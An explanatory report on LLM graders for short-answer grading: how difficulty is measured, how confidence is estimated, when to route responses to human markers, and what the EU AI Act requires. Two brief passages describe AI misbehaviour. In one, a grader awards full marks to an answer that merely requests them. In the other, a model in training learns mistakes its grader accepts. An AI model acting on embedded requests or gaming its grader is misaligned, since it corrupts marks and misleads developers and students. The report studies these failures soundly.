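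A second language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even when their words differ. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers defined a response's distance from the others as 1 minus its average similarity to the five most similar responses in the collection, so unusual responses have large distances.

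They split the reference answer at punctuation marks and counted a part as missing if the response contained fewer than half of that part's words.

All these correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, so entailment accounts for 0.30² = 0.09, or 9%, of the variation in difficulty on SciEntsBank. Predicting difficulty from entailment would leave a typical error of about 1.05, only slightly less than the 1.1 or so (the standard deviation of the difficulties) from guessing the average every time.

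Noise in the difficulty estimates explains little of this weakness. In the researchers' simulation, estimated difficulties correlated at 0.896 with the true ones, which implies that entailment would account for about 11% of the variation in true difficulty. The percentages for different features can't be added because the features overlap. A response that repeats the reference answer's words will usually also resemble it in meaning and follow from it.

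The gold labels may also explain part of the pattern. The reference answer usually entails correct responses. If the graders were better at recognising correct responses than others, entailment would correlate with difficulty even if it made no difference among responses with the same label. Calculating the correlations separately for each label would test this.

### What human markers disagree about

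Padó and Padó looked for similar patterns in people's marks. They studied about 32,000 answers from six collections. Two people had marked each answer, and Padó and Padó counted a disagreement when the two scores differed by at least half the available points. They found that markers disagreed on about 10% of the answers overall, ranging from 4% in the US immigration quiz to 23% in a university programming class.

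They had to leave out SciEntsBank and Beetle, which provide only one grade for each response. Their results can therefore show whether people and models find the same kinds of response hard, but not whether they find the same individual responses hard.

In tests of subject knowledge, the odds that human graders agreed were about 36% lower for an answer one standard deviation longer than average. Length hardly mattered for the 17 LLM graders. However, length also had no significant effect on human agreement in the immigration quiz, which had by far the shortest answers of the six collections. The LLM graders were tested on SciEntsBank and Beetle, which also consist of short answers, so the contrast may come from the answers rather than from a difference between people and models.

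Markers agreed more often on correct answers than on incorrect ones. In a subject test, the odds of agreement were about three times as high for correct answers when a question needed only recall, but only 1.3 times as high when it needed understanding. Padó and Padó suggest that markers can compare a correct answer with the reference answer, but usually have no list of the many possible wrong answers. Comparison with the reference answer could also explain why models did better on responses that the reference answer entailed.

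Unusual answers caused more disagreement in subject tests, which matches the result for models, but less in language-skills tests. Padó and Padó trust this finding less than the first two. When they analysed the collections separately, only one subject collection and one language collection showed it.

People may also disagree because of the marking scheme. One question in a German course asked students to name three requirements from a job advertisement, and a student named two. The markers could only choose between correct and incorrect. One accepted the answer because both requirements were right, and the other rejected it because the third was missing. They might have agreed if they could have marked it partly correct.

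### Comparing people and models on the same summaries

A direct test needs people and models to rate the same items. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong and colleagues used SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had the 17 models from the short-answer study rate the summaries in the same way.

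#### The Many-Facet Rasch Model

Some raters are stricter than others, and high ratings are harder to get on some dimensions. The Many-Facet Rasch Model separates these effects from the quality of the summary. For summary $i$, rater $r$ and dimension $d$, it sets the log-odds of a rating of $c+1$ rather than $c$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{rating} = c+1)}{P(\text{rating} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

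Here $\theta_i$ is the summary's quality, $\rho_r$ is the rater's severity, $\delta_d$ is the dimension's severity, and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of the step from $c$ to $c+1$.

Suppose the four steps have difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the dimension has a severity of 0, and the summary has a quality of 1. The expected rating is then 3.9 from a rater of average severity ($\rho = 0$) and 3.0 from a strict one ($\rho = 1$).

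Residual hardness is the average distance between the actual ratings and the expected ones:

$$H_{id} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} |y_{rid} - \hat{y}_{rid}|$$

Here $R$ is the number of raters, $y$ is a rating and $\hat{y}$ is its expected value. If the average rater gives a 4 and the strict one a 3, residual hardness is below 0.1, because the difference in severity explains the gap. If the average rater gives a 1 and the strict one a 5, their ratings are 2.9 and 2.0 points from the expected values, so residual hardness is about 2.4.

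#### Agreement on quality but not on hardness

The researchers fitted the model separately to the people's ratings and the LLMs' ratings. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.372. Residual hardness correlated at only 0.145 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension, so hardness for one group accounts for about 2% of the variation in hardness for the other.

The result was similar when the researchers left out the smallest models and the crowd workers. The table shows rank correlations.

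| Raters compared | Quality | Residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All people and all 17 models | 0.371 | 0.089 |
| All people and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.408 | 0.039 |
| The three experts and the same seven models | 0.688 | 0.092 |

In the last row, the larger models ranked the summaries by quality much as experts did, but the ratings that didn't fit the experts' pattern were almost unrelated to those that didn't fit the models' pattern. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, so today's best models could give a different result.

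Noise probably accounts for part of the gap between the two columns. With all the people included, the estimate of a summary's quality uses 32 ratings, eight on each of four dimensions. The estimate of residual hardness on one dimension uses only eight, or three with only the experts. Splitting each group of raters in half and comparing the halves would show how strong a correlation to expect if people and models found the same items hard.

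Residual hardness also differs from grading difficulty. It uses no gold labels, so it doesn't show whether a rating is wrong. It can also be high when raters agree completely, because the model uses a single quality value for each summary across all four dimensions. Suppose a summary is well written but false, and every rater gives it a 1 for factual consistency and a 5 for everything else. If the dimensions are equally severe, the expected rating for consistency is about 4, so residual hardness is about 3 even though nobody found the summary hard to judge.

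This problem may affect the models' results more than the people's. Within each dimension, the rank correlation between residual hardness and a weighted measure of agreement was between −0.83 and −0.87 for people, so hardness mostly reflected disagreement. For models it was between −0.37 and −0.62. The researchers warn that hardness may mean different things for the two groups.

#### Factual consistency and coherence

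Cong and colleagues called an item hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median. The next table shows the share of hard items in each dimension.

| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

Each group has its own median, so half of all items are hard for each group. The table therefore shows where each group's hard items are concentrated, not which group is better at the task. The researchers suggest that factual consistency is harder for models because they have to check each claim against the article. Coherence depends more on overall impressions, and people may have different standards for it.

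The difference between types of summary was smaller. For summaries made of sentences copied from the article, 39% of items were hard for people and 52% were hard for models.

About 23% of all items were easy for people but hard for models. The figure would be 25% if what people find hard were unrelated to what models find hard, so models are only slightly less likely than usual to find an item hard when people find it easy.

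The researchers also tried to predict these cases with a simple statistical model. It used the words in the article and the summary, their lengths, the numbers and negations in the summary, and whether the summary consisted of copied sentences. Given one of these cases and one other item, the model would pick out the case 63% of the time (its AUROC), compared with 50% for random guessing. Its average precision was 34%, compared with 23% for random guessing, and fell to 29% on articles it had not seen in training.

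### Ten tasks from school tests

Michael Hardy's *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (March 2026) compares people and models across whole tasks instead of individual items. It combines 890 results from eight studies in which language models scored the same ten short-answer tasks from US school tests. Each result is the quadratic weighted kappa between a model's scores and human scores on one task. Hardy tested whether models did better on tasks where two human markers agreed more closely, while allowing for differences such as model size and whether the task involved reading comprehension.

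There was no observed effect. The coefficient for human agreement was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28.

The task that people scored most consistently was the hardest for models. Students read a story and had to name one trait of a character called Rose, with a supporting detail. Human markers had a kappa of 0.97 with each other, while the best language model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 reached 0.50. Some students wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which are a passing emotion and an action rather than traits. Human markers easily recognized this, but models often accepted these answers. In Hardy's informal tests, more detailed instructions made little difference.

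#### How much ten tasks can show

The 890 results contain only ten values of human agreement, one for each task, so they are much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a model's kappa is 0.60 on a task where human markers agree at 0.75. If the coefficient applies to the transformed kappas that Hardy describes, then on a task where human markers agree at 0.96, the model's kappa could be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.75 within the interval. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial effect in either direction.

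*Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (Shermis, 2024) reports results on the same ten tasks that show how uncertain such a comparison is. GPT-4o built statistical models to predict the answers' scores instead of grading the answers directly. The kappas of the most successful type of model correlate at 0.37 with human agreement, but with so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from −0.34 to 0.81. Leaving out the task about Rose raises the correlation to 0.49.

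Hardy's adjustment for reading tasks may also hide that people and models both have more trouble with those tasks. In the test data that Shermis reports, human agreement averages 0.84 on the five reading tasks and 0.93 on the five science tasks. Models did worse on reading tasks too. Because the analysis has a separate term for reading, the coefficient for human agreement doesn't include this shared pattern.

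Another limitation is that many of the results come from BERT and similar small models that researchers trained on human scores for these tasks, and the newest OpenAI model tested is GPT-4.1 mini. Current models might handle the question about Rose better.

Models could find the same tasks hard as people do without finding the same responses hard within each task. Human agreement still limits how well a grader can appear to perform, because inconsistent markers produce unreliable gold labels. If two markers agree at 0.75, even a perfect grader would reach only about 0.87 against one marker's scores. Hardy therefore recommends using human agreement to check label quality, not to predict how well a model will do.

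### What each measure of difficulty can be used for

Other models are probably a better guide than people to what a model will find hard. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, LLM graders agreed with each other more than with people in almost every comparison, and people usually agreed more with each other than with LLMs. Shared scoring habits make it more likely that LLMs will make the same mistakes, though they don't prove that LLMs find the same responses hard. By contrast, the two experts in the biology study agreed fairly closely on the partly correct answers that LLMs often misgraded.

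There is less evidence about human effort. People took longer over the pairs in Feng and colleagues' hard set, but this doesn't show that models misjudge the individual pairs that take people longest.

| Measure | Suitable use | Unsuitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Text features, such as entailment | Sorting responses into rough bands without using graders' verdicts | Predicting whether a grader will misgrade a particular response |
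| Disagreement between people | Finding doubtful gold labels and unclear marking rules | Assuming that a model will be accurate wherever people agree |
| Time that people take | Estimating the cost of human marking | Ranking responses by how hard they are for models |
| Mistakes by other LLMs | Finding responses that a similar LLM is likely to misgrade | Deciding whether the gold label is right |

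A more direct test would have several people independently regrade a random sample of SciEntsBank responses and record how long each response takes. For each response, researchers could then compare the markers' disagreement and marking time with the difficulty estimate from the 17 graders. They would need enough markers per response to measure disagreement reliably, since two people can agree by chance on a response that would divide a larger group.

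## Choosing a grader for use

A test collection rarely has the same mix of easy and hard responses as the exam or training run where a grader will be used. Overall accuracy depends on that mix, so anyone choosing between two graders should recalculate each one's overall accuracy using the share of responses they expect in each difficulty band. New responses don't have the gold labels needed to estimate their difficulty, so one way to find these shares is to have people mark a random sample, run the original panel of graders on it, and estimate the difficulties while keeping the graders' abilities at their earlier values. The proportion of the sample in each original band is then a rough estimate of that band's share of the new responses.

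### The break-even point between two graders

On SciEntsBank, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 62.5% in the four easier bands and 4.1% in the hardest, while OpenChat-3.5 averaged 51.8% and 15.9%. Let $h$ be the share of responses in use that are as hard as the hardest band, and suppose the other four bands remain equally common. The two graders have the same expected accuracy when

$$62.5 - 58.4h = 51.8 - 35.9h$$

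which gives $h = 10.7/22.5$, or about 48%.

| Share of responses as hard as band 5 | Qwen3.5-9B | OpenChat-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| 20% (as in the test) | 50.8% | 44.6% |
| 40% | 39.1% | 37.4% |
| 60% | 27.5% | 30.3% |

OpenChat is more accurate than Qwen only if nearly half of the responses or more are as hard as the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank. At the break-even point, both graders are right about 35% of the time. Even with no responses that hard, Qwen would get more than a third of the labels wrong, so neither grader is accurate enough to mark without supervision. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than both in the easier bands and in the hardest, so it would be a better choice whatever the share of hard responses.

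The same calculation can test Cong and colleagues' suggestion that, of two graders with similar average accuracy, the one whose accuracy falls less on harder responses may suit practical use better. Two graders that tie on the test break even when 20% of responses are as hard as the test's hardest fifth. The grader that is better on those responses will be more accurate overall if they make up more than 20% of the responses in use, and less accurate if they make up less. The suggestion therefore holds only if real responses are harder than the test, and Cong and colleagues offer no evidence that they are.

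They also suggest sending difficult responses to human markers, which instead favours a grader whose mistakes are concentrated in those responses. Suppose people mark the hardest fifth of 1,000 responses. Qwen would make about 300 mistakes on the remaining 800, and OpenChat about 386. If the two had made the same number of mistakes overall, the one that was worse on the hardest fifth would be the better choice.

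### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. If $w_k$ is the share of responses in band $k$, $a_k$ is the grader's accuracy there and $m_k$ is the cost of a mistake, the expected cost per response is

$$\sum_k w_k\,(1-a_k)\,m_k$$

With the test's mix of easier and harder responses, OpenChat would do less expected harm than Qwen only if a mistake on a response in the hardest band were at least 3.6 times as harmful as a mistake on an easier one. That seems unlikely in an exam. A wrong mark on an ambiguous answer may do less harm than one on a clear answer, because a second human marker might have made the same decision. The ratio could be higher for feedback during a course, where students with half-right answers may have the most to gain from accurate comments.

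Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can also differ in how much harm they do. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, GLM-5.3 made more wrong acceptances than Claude Haiku 4.5 (51 to 34) but fewer wrong rejections (8 to 29), so Haiku is the better choice if a wrong acceptance is more than about 1.24 times as bad as a wrong rejection. A developer who uses the grader to reward a model may well think it is, because a wrong acceptance teaches the model to repeat a mistake, but a student who loses marks for a correct answer would weigh the two mistakes differently.

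### Sending uncertain responses to people

A grader can mark some responses itself and leave the rest to people. If a human mark costs $C_h$, a mistake by the grader costs $C_m$, and the grader has a probability $p$ of being right, then a person should mark the response whenever

$$p < 1 - \frac{C_h}{C_m}$$

Suppose a teacher takes one minute to mark a response, and each wrong mark from the grader leads to five minutes of complaints and corrections. The teacher should then mark every response on which the grader is less than 80% likely to be right. This rule assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes and that someone can estimate how likely the grader is to be right on each response.

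#### Estimating the grader's confidence

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, compared several ways to estimate it. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, mark 4,562 SciEntsBank responses as correct or incorrect, and measured its confidence in three ways:

- Self-reported confidence is the probability that the model gives when the prompt asks for one.
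- Label probability is how likely the model is to produce the chosen label rather than the other one, based on its internal word probabilities.
- Consistency is how often the model gives the same label when it marks the response again at higher temperatures.

They also estimated how ambiguous each response was. They took a tenth of the responses, about 456, as a calibration set with human labels and grouped them into clusters by meaning. A cluster's entropy measures how mixed its labels are. It is 0.47 if nine out of ten responses are correct, and reaches its maximum of 1 if half are. A new response gets the entropy of the nearest cluster. "By letting it sit in a dish for a day" and the response about the cup left overnight would probably land in the same cluster, although their official labels differ.

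Finally, the researchers trained a statistical model on the calibration set to combine the three confidence measures, the entropy and the response length into one score. The table shows how far each measure was from the grader's actual accuracy after the researchers adjusted them all on the same human labels.

| Confidence measure | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 5.1 points | 25.9 points |
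| Label probability | 9.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Consistency | 2.9 points | 27.9 points |
| Combined, without entropy | 6.6 points | 15.5 points |
| Combined, with entropy | 4.4 points | 10.0 points |

Consistency has the smallest average gap but the largest single gap. If that gap fell at the teacher's threshold of 80%, the grader could be right on only about 52% of responses there. The combined score with entropy has a slightly larger average gap but is much less likely to be that far off at a particular threshold.

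#### How much accuracy improves

The grader was 70.4% accurate when it marked every response. When the 40% of responses with the lowest combined scores went to people, its accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. In 1,000 responses, the grader would make 296 mistakes if it marked them all, but only about 60 if it marked the 600 it was most confident about. The other 400 account for about 236 of the 296 mistakes, or 80%. If people marked those 400 perfectly, about 94% of all the marks would be right.

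These figures also imply that the grader was right on only 41% of the responses it handed over, so reversing all those verdicts would have been right 59% of the time. The combined score, which was trained on human labels, therefore detects where the grader tends to be wrong as well as where it is uncertain. Those labels came from the same collection as the test responses, so they probably included other answers to the same questions. The gain could be smaller for a teacher who has just written a new question and has no such labels.

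Agreement between repeated runs separated good verdicts from bad ones less well. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the question, reference answer and marking guidelines for SciEntsBank responses, and ran it ten times on each response. The system kept a label only if enough runs agreed, and otherwise left the response to a person. Deng and colleagues raised the required agreement from 55% to 95%, at which point all ten runs must agree.

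| Marking scheme | Share graded automatically | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, lowest threshold | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two labels, highest threshold | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five labels, lowest threshold | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five labels, highest threshold | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With five labels, the stricter threshold sent another 38.8% of the responses to people but raised the grader's accuracy on the rest by less than 5 points. The grader had been right on about 53% of those extra responses, not much worse than its 64.1% on the ones it kept. With this threshold, the teacher would mark nearly half of the responses by hand, and more than a third of the grader's remaining labels would still be wrong.

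Training a model on past marks can give better results. In *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), Raikote, Randl and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on marked answers and adjusted its confidence on a separate set. On a data-mining course, it graded 35% of the answers automatically with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.54 on the answers it left to people. On engineering questions, raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the share it graded from 90% to 45% and raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.84. The abstract describes expert-level quality (a kappa of at least 0.80) across all three datasets, but the best kappa on SciEntsBank was 0.76.

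#### Confident mistakes

Any method based on confidence will miss mistakes that the grader makes confidently. *CHiLLER* (2026), which describes a similar system for teachers, found that how well confidence matched accuracy depended strongly on the course. One poorly adapted grader gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that contained only a request for full marks.

Repeated marking also misses errors that the grader makes every time. *What a difference two years make* (2026) revisits a 2024 study of handwritten physics exams, in which researchers kept the AI's scores for 212 of 252 exams, mainly because the scores barely changed when the system marked the exams again. But a wrong score was also stable if the system misread the student's handwriting the same way each time.

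#### Sorting by predicted difficulty

People can also choose which responses to mark by predicting difficulty from the text instead of using the grader's confidence. Cong and colleagues argue that this gives teachers a clearer reason to check a response, such as that it contradicts the reference answer. People can also make this prediction before running any grader.

Even the best text feature, entailment by the reference answer, correlated with difficulty at only −0.30 on SciEntsBank. If entailment and difficulty both follow a bell curve, the fifth of responses with the lowest entailment would contain only about a third of the hardest fifth. The table shows each grader's accuracy on the remaining 80% of responses when people grade the fifth that look hardest.

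| Share of the hardest band that people catch | Qwen3.5-9B | OpenChat-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (perfect prediction) | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 47.3% |
| 33% (entailment alone) | 52.7% | 45.8% |
| 20% (random choice) | 50.8% | 44.6% |

Choosing by entailment would raise Qwen's accuracy by about 2 points over a random choice, compared with nearly 12 for perfect prediction. The real gain might be a little larger, because the calculation treats the four easier bands as alike, and entailment would also pick out some of the harder responses among them. Qwen still beats OpenChat in every row, but it loses more than OpenChat when the prediction is poor, because most of its advantage depends on someone else marking the hard responses.

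Predicted difficulty and confidence work better together than either does alone. The entropy in the confidence study is effectively a prediction of difficulty. Adding it to the combined score cut the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) from 0.172 to 0.138.

### When the mix changes

A grader that suits this year's responses may not suit next year's. The more steeply a grader's accuracy falls on harder responses, the more its overall accuracy depends on how many of them it has to grade. If a weaker class writes more half-right answers and the share of very hard responses grows from 20% to 35%, Qwen's expected accuracy falls from 50.8% to 42.0%, and OpenChat's from 44.6% to 39.2%. Qwen is still ahead, but its lead shrinks from 6.2 percentage points to 2.8.

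Reweighting can predict these changes only if accuracy within each band stays the same. New questions can also change that accuracy, because a grader may misunderstand a question and misgrade even clear answers to it. Raikote and colleagues tested their system on 30 SciEntsBank questions that were not in its training data. After each batch, they retrained it on the human marks for the responses it had passed to human graders. Its kappa on the answers it graded automatically was 0.76 in the second batch, 0.41 in the third and 0.72 in the fourth. A school that had stopped checking after the second batch would have missed the drop in the third. Part of the variation could be chance, because each figure comes from fewer than 90 answers if the batches were of equal size.

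The mix also changes when developers use a grader to train a model. As the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but they become harder to spot. Suppose that half of its solutions are correct at first, and that the grader accepts 95% of the correct ones and rejects 68% of the incorrect ones. Later, 80% of the solutions are correct, and the grader still accepts 95% of those but rejects only 17% of the incorrect ones. (Zhou and colleagues measured rejection rates of 68% and 17% for one grader on a weak and a strong author.)

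The grader's overall accuracy falls only from 81.5% to 79.4%, but the share of the model's mistakes that it rewards rises from 32% to 83%. Training makes this worse if the model learns to make the kinds of mistake that the grader accepts. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy could miss the problem, so it is important to remeasure the true negative rate on the model's latest solutions.

### How many responses to mark by hand

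When the questions, the students, the prompt or either model changes, someone should re-estimate the mix and remeasure the grader's accuracy in each band. If the system uses its confidence to decide which responses to hand to people, someone should also check that confidence.

To estimate an accuracy of $a$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, people have to mark about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

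responses in each band.

| Accuracy in the band | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 |

If the accuracies aren't known in advance, 97 responses per band is a reasonable minimum. Five bands then need 485 responses, which is also enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about 4.5 points if the bands are equally common. That is feasible for an exam board or an AI developer, but not for a teacher with one class, who would do better to use two bands or mark everything by hand.

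Several things can increase the amount of marking needed. A sample with several answers to each question has to be larger than one with a single answer to each. Measuring the true negative rate requires enough incorrect responses, and if only a fifth of the responses in a band are incorrect, finding 97 of them means marking about 485. The hardest band may also need two markers for each response.

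Comparing two graders on the same responses takes even more labels. If exactly one grader is right on 30% of the responses in a band, an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference in accuracy requires about 230 labeled responses, and a 5-point difference requires about 940. Confirming a small gap between two graders in a single band is rarely worth that much labeling.

The sample must include responses that the grader marked with confidence as well as those it handed over to a human, because otherwise nobody will find its confident mistakes. Raikote and colleagues readjusted their system's confidence after each batch using the answers it had accepted. This was possible because the official grades were already available. A school would have no human grades for those answers unless a teacher marked some of them for this purpose.

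### Correcting a total for the grader's mistakes

Sometimes the result that matters is a total, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. It's possible to correct a total for the grader's mistakes without knowing which verdicts are wrong. If a share $c$ of the responses are really correct, the share that the grader accepts is

$$A = c \times \text{TPR} + (1-c)(1-\text{TNR})$$

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Solving for $c$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

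$$c = \frac{A - (1-\text{TNR})}{\text{TPR} - (1-\text{TNR})}$$

The two rates usually differ between easy and hard responses, so it's safer to correct each group, or stratum, separately and then combine the results. Consider an imaginary grader with these rates:

| | Easy responses | Hard responses |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 75% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 70% |
| True negative rate | 90% | 40% |
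| Accepted by the grader | 73.75% | 63% |

If 80% of the responses are easy, 66% are truly correct, but the grader accepts 71.6%. Correcting with a single pair of rates for all the responses gives the true 66%, as long as the mix of easy and hard responses stays the same. If the share of hard responses rises to half, the true figure falls to 52.5%, but the same pair of rates gives 61%. Correcting the easy and hard responses separately still gives 52.5%.

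The grader is weakest on the hard stratum, where it accepts 70% of the correct responses and 60% of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts there carry very little information. If it accepted 64% of the hard responses instead of 63%, the estimated share of correct ones would rise from 30% to 40%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this instability by restricting the grader's estimated error rates to plausible ranges based on human labels. They combine a small set of responses marked by both people and the grader with a much larger set marked only by the grader. They then find the failure rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that best explain both sets together.

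The range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the labels and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. The interval narrows as people mark more responses. If the grader accepts 14 of 20 responses that people marked correct, the interval for its true positive rate is about 57% to 79%. If it accepts 140 of 200, the interval is 66% to 73%.

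In the stratified version, Shen and colleagues divide the responses into equal groups by the grader's confidence and estimate separate rates for each group. They tested the method mainly on estimating how often a small classifier mislabelled toxic comments and how often the Alpaca-7B model gave unsafe answers. Without strata, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of existing methods. With strata, it was up to 23% lower on the comments and just over 30% lower on the unsafe answers, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. If squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of human labels, a 30% reduction has about the same effect as marking 43% more responses by hand.

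The limits can also introduce a bias if the true rate lies outside them. The theoretical analysis of fixed error rates shows that such a bias persists as the grader marks more responses, while the benefit of lower variance shrinks. The method handles only two labels, so it would suit a correct-or-incorrect version of SciEntsBank but not the five-label one. Correcting the total also does not fix wrong marks for individual students.

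### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education as high-risk. These include systems that grade tests and exams counting towards a final evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page. Under the European Commission's *Article 15* text, providers must design such systems to be appropriately and consistently accurate, and must state in the instructions for use how accurate they are and how this was measured. The article doesn't require separate figures for easy and hard cases. The providers' duties apply from 2 December 2027 under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
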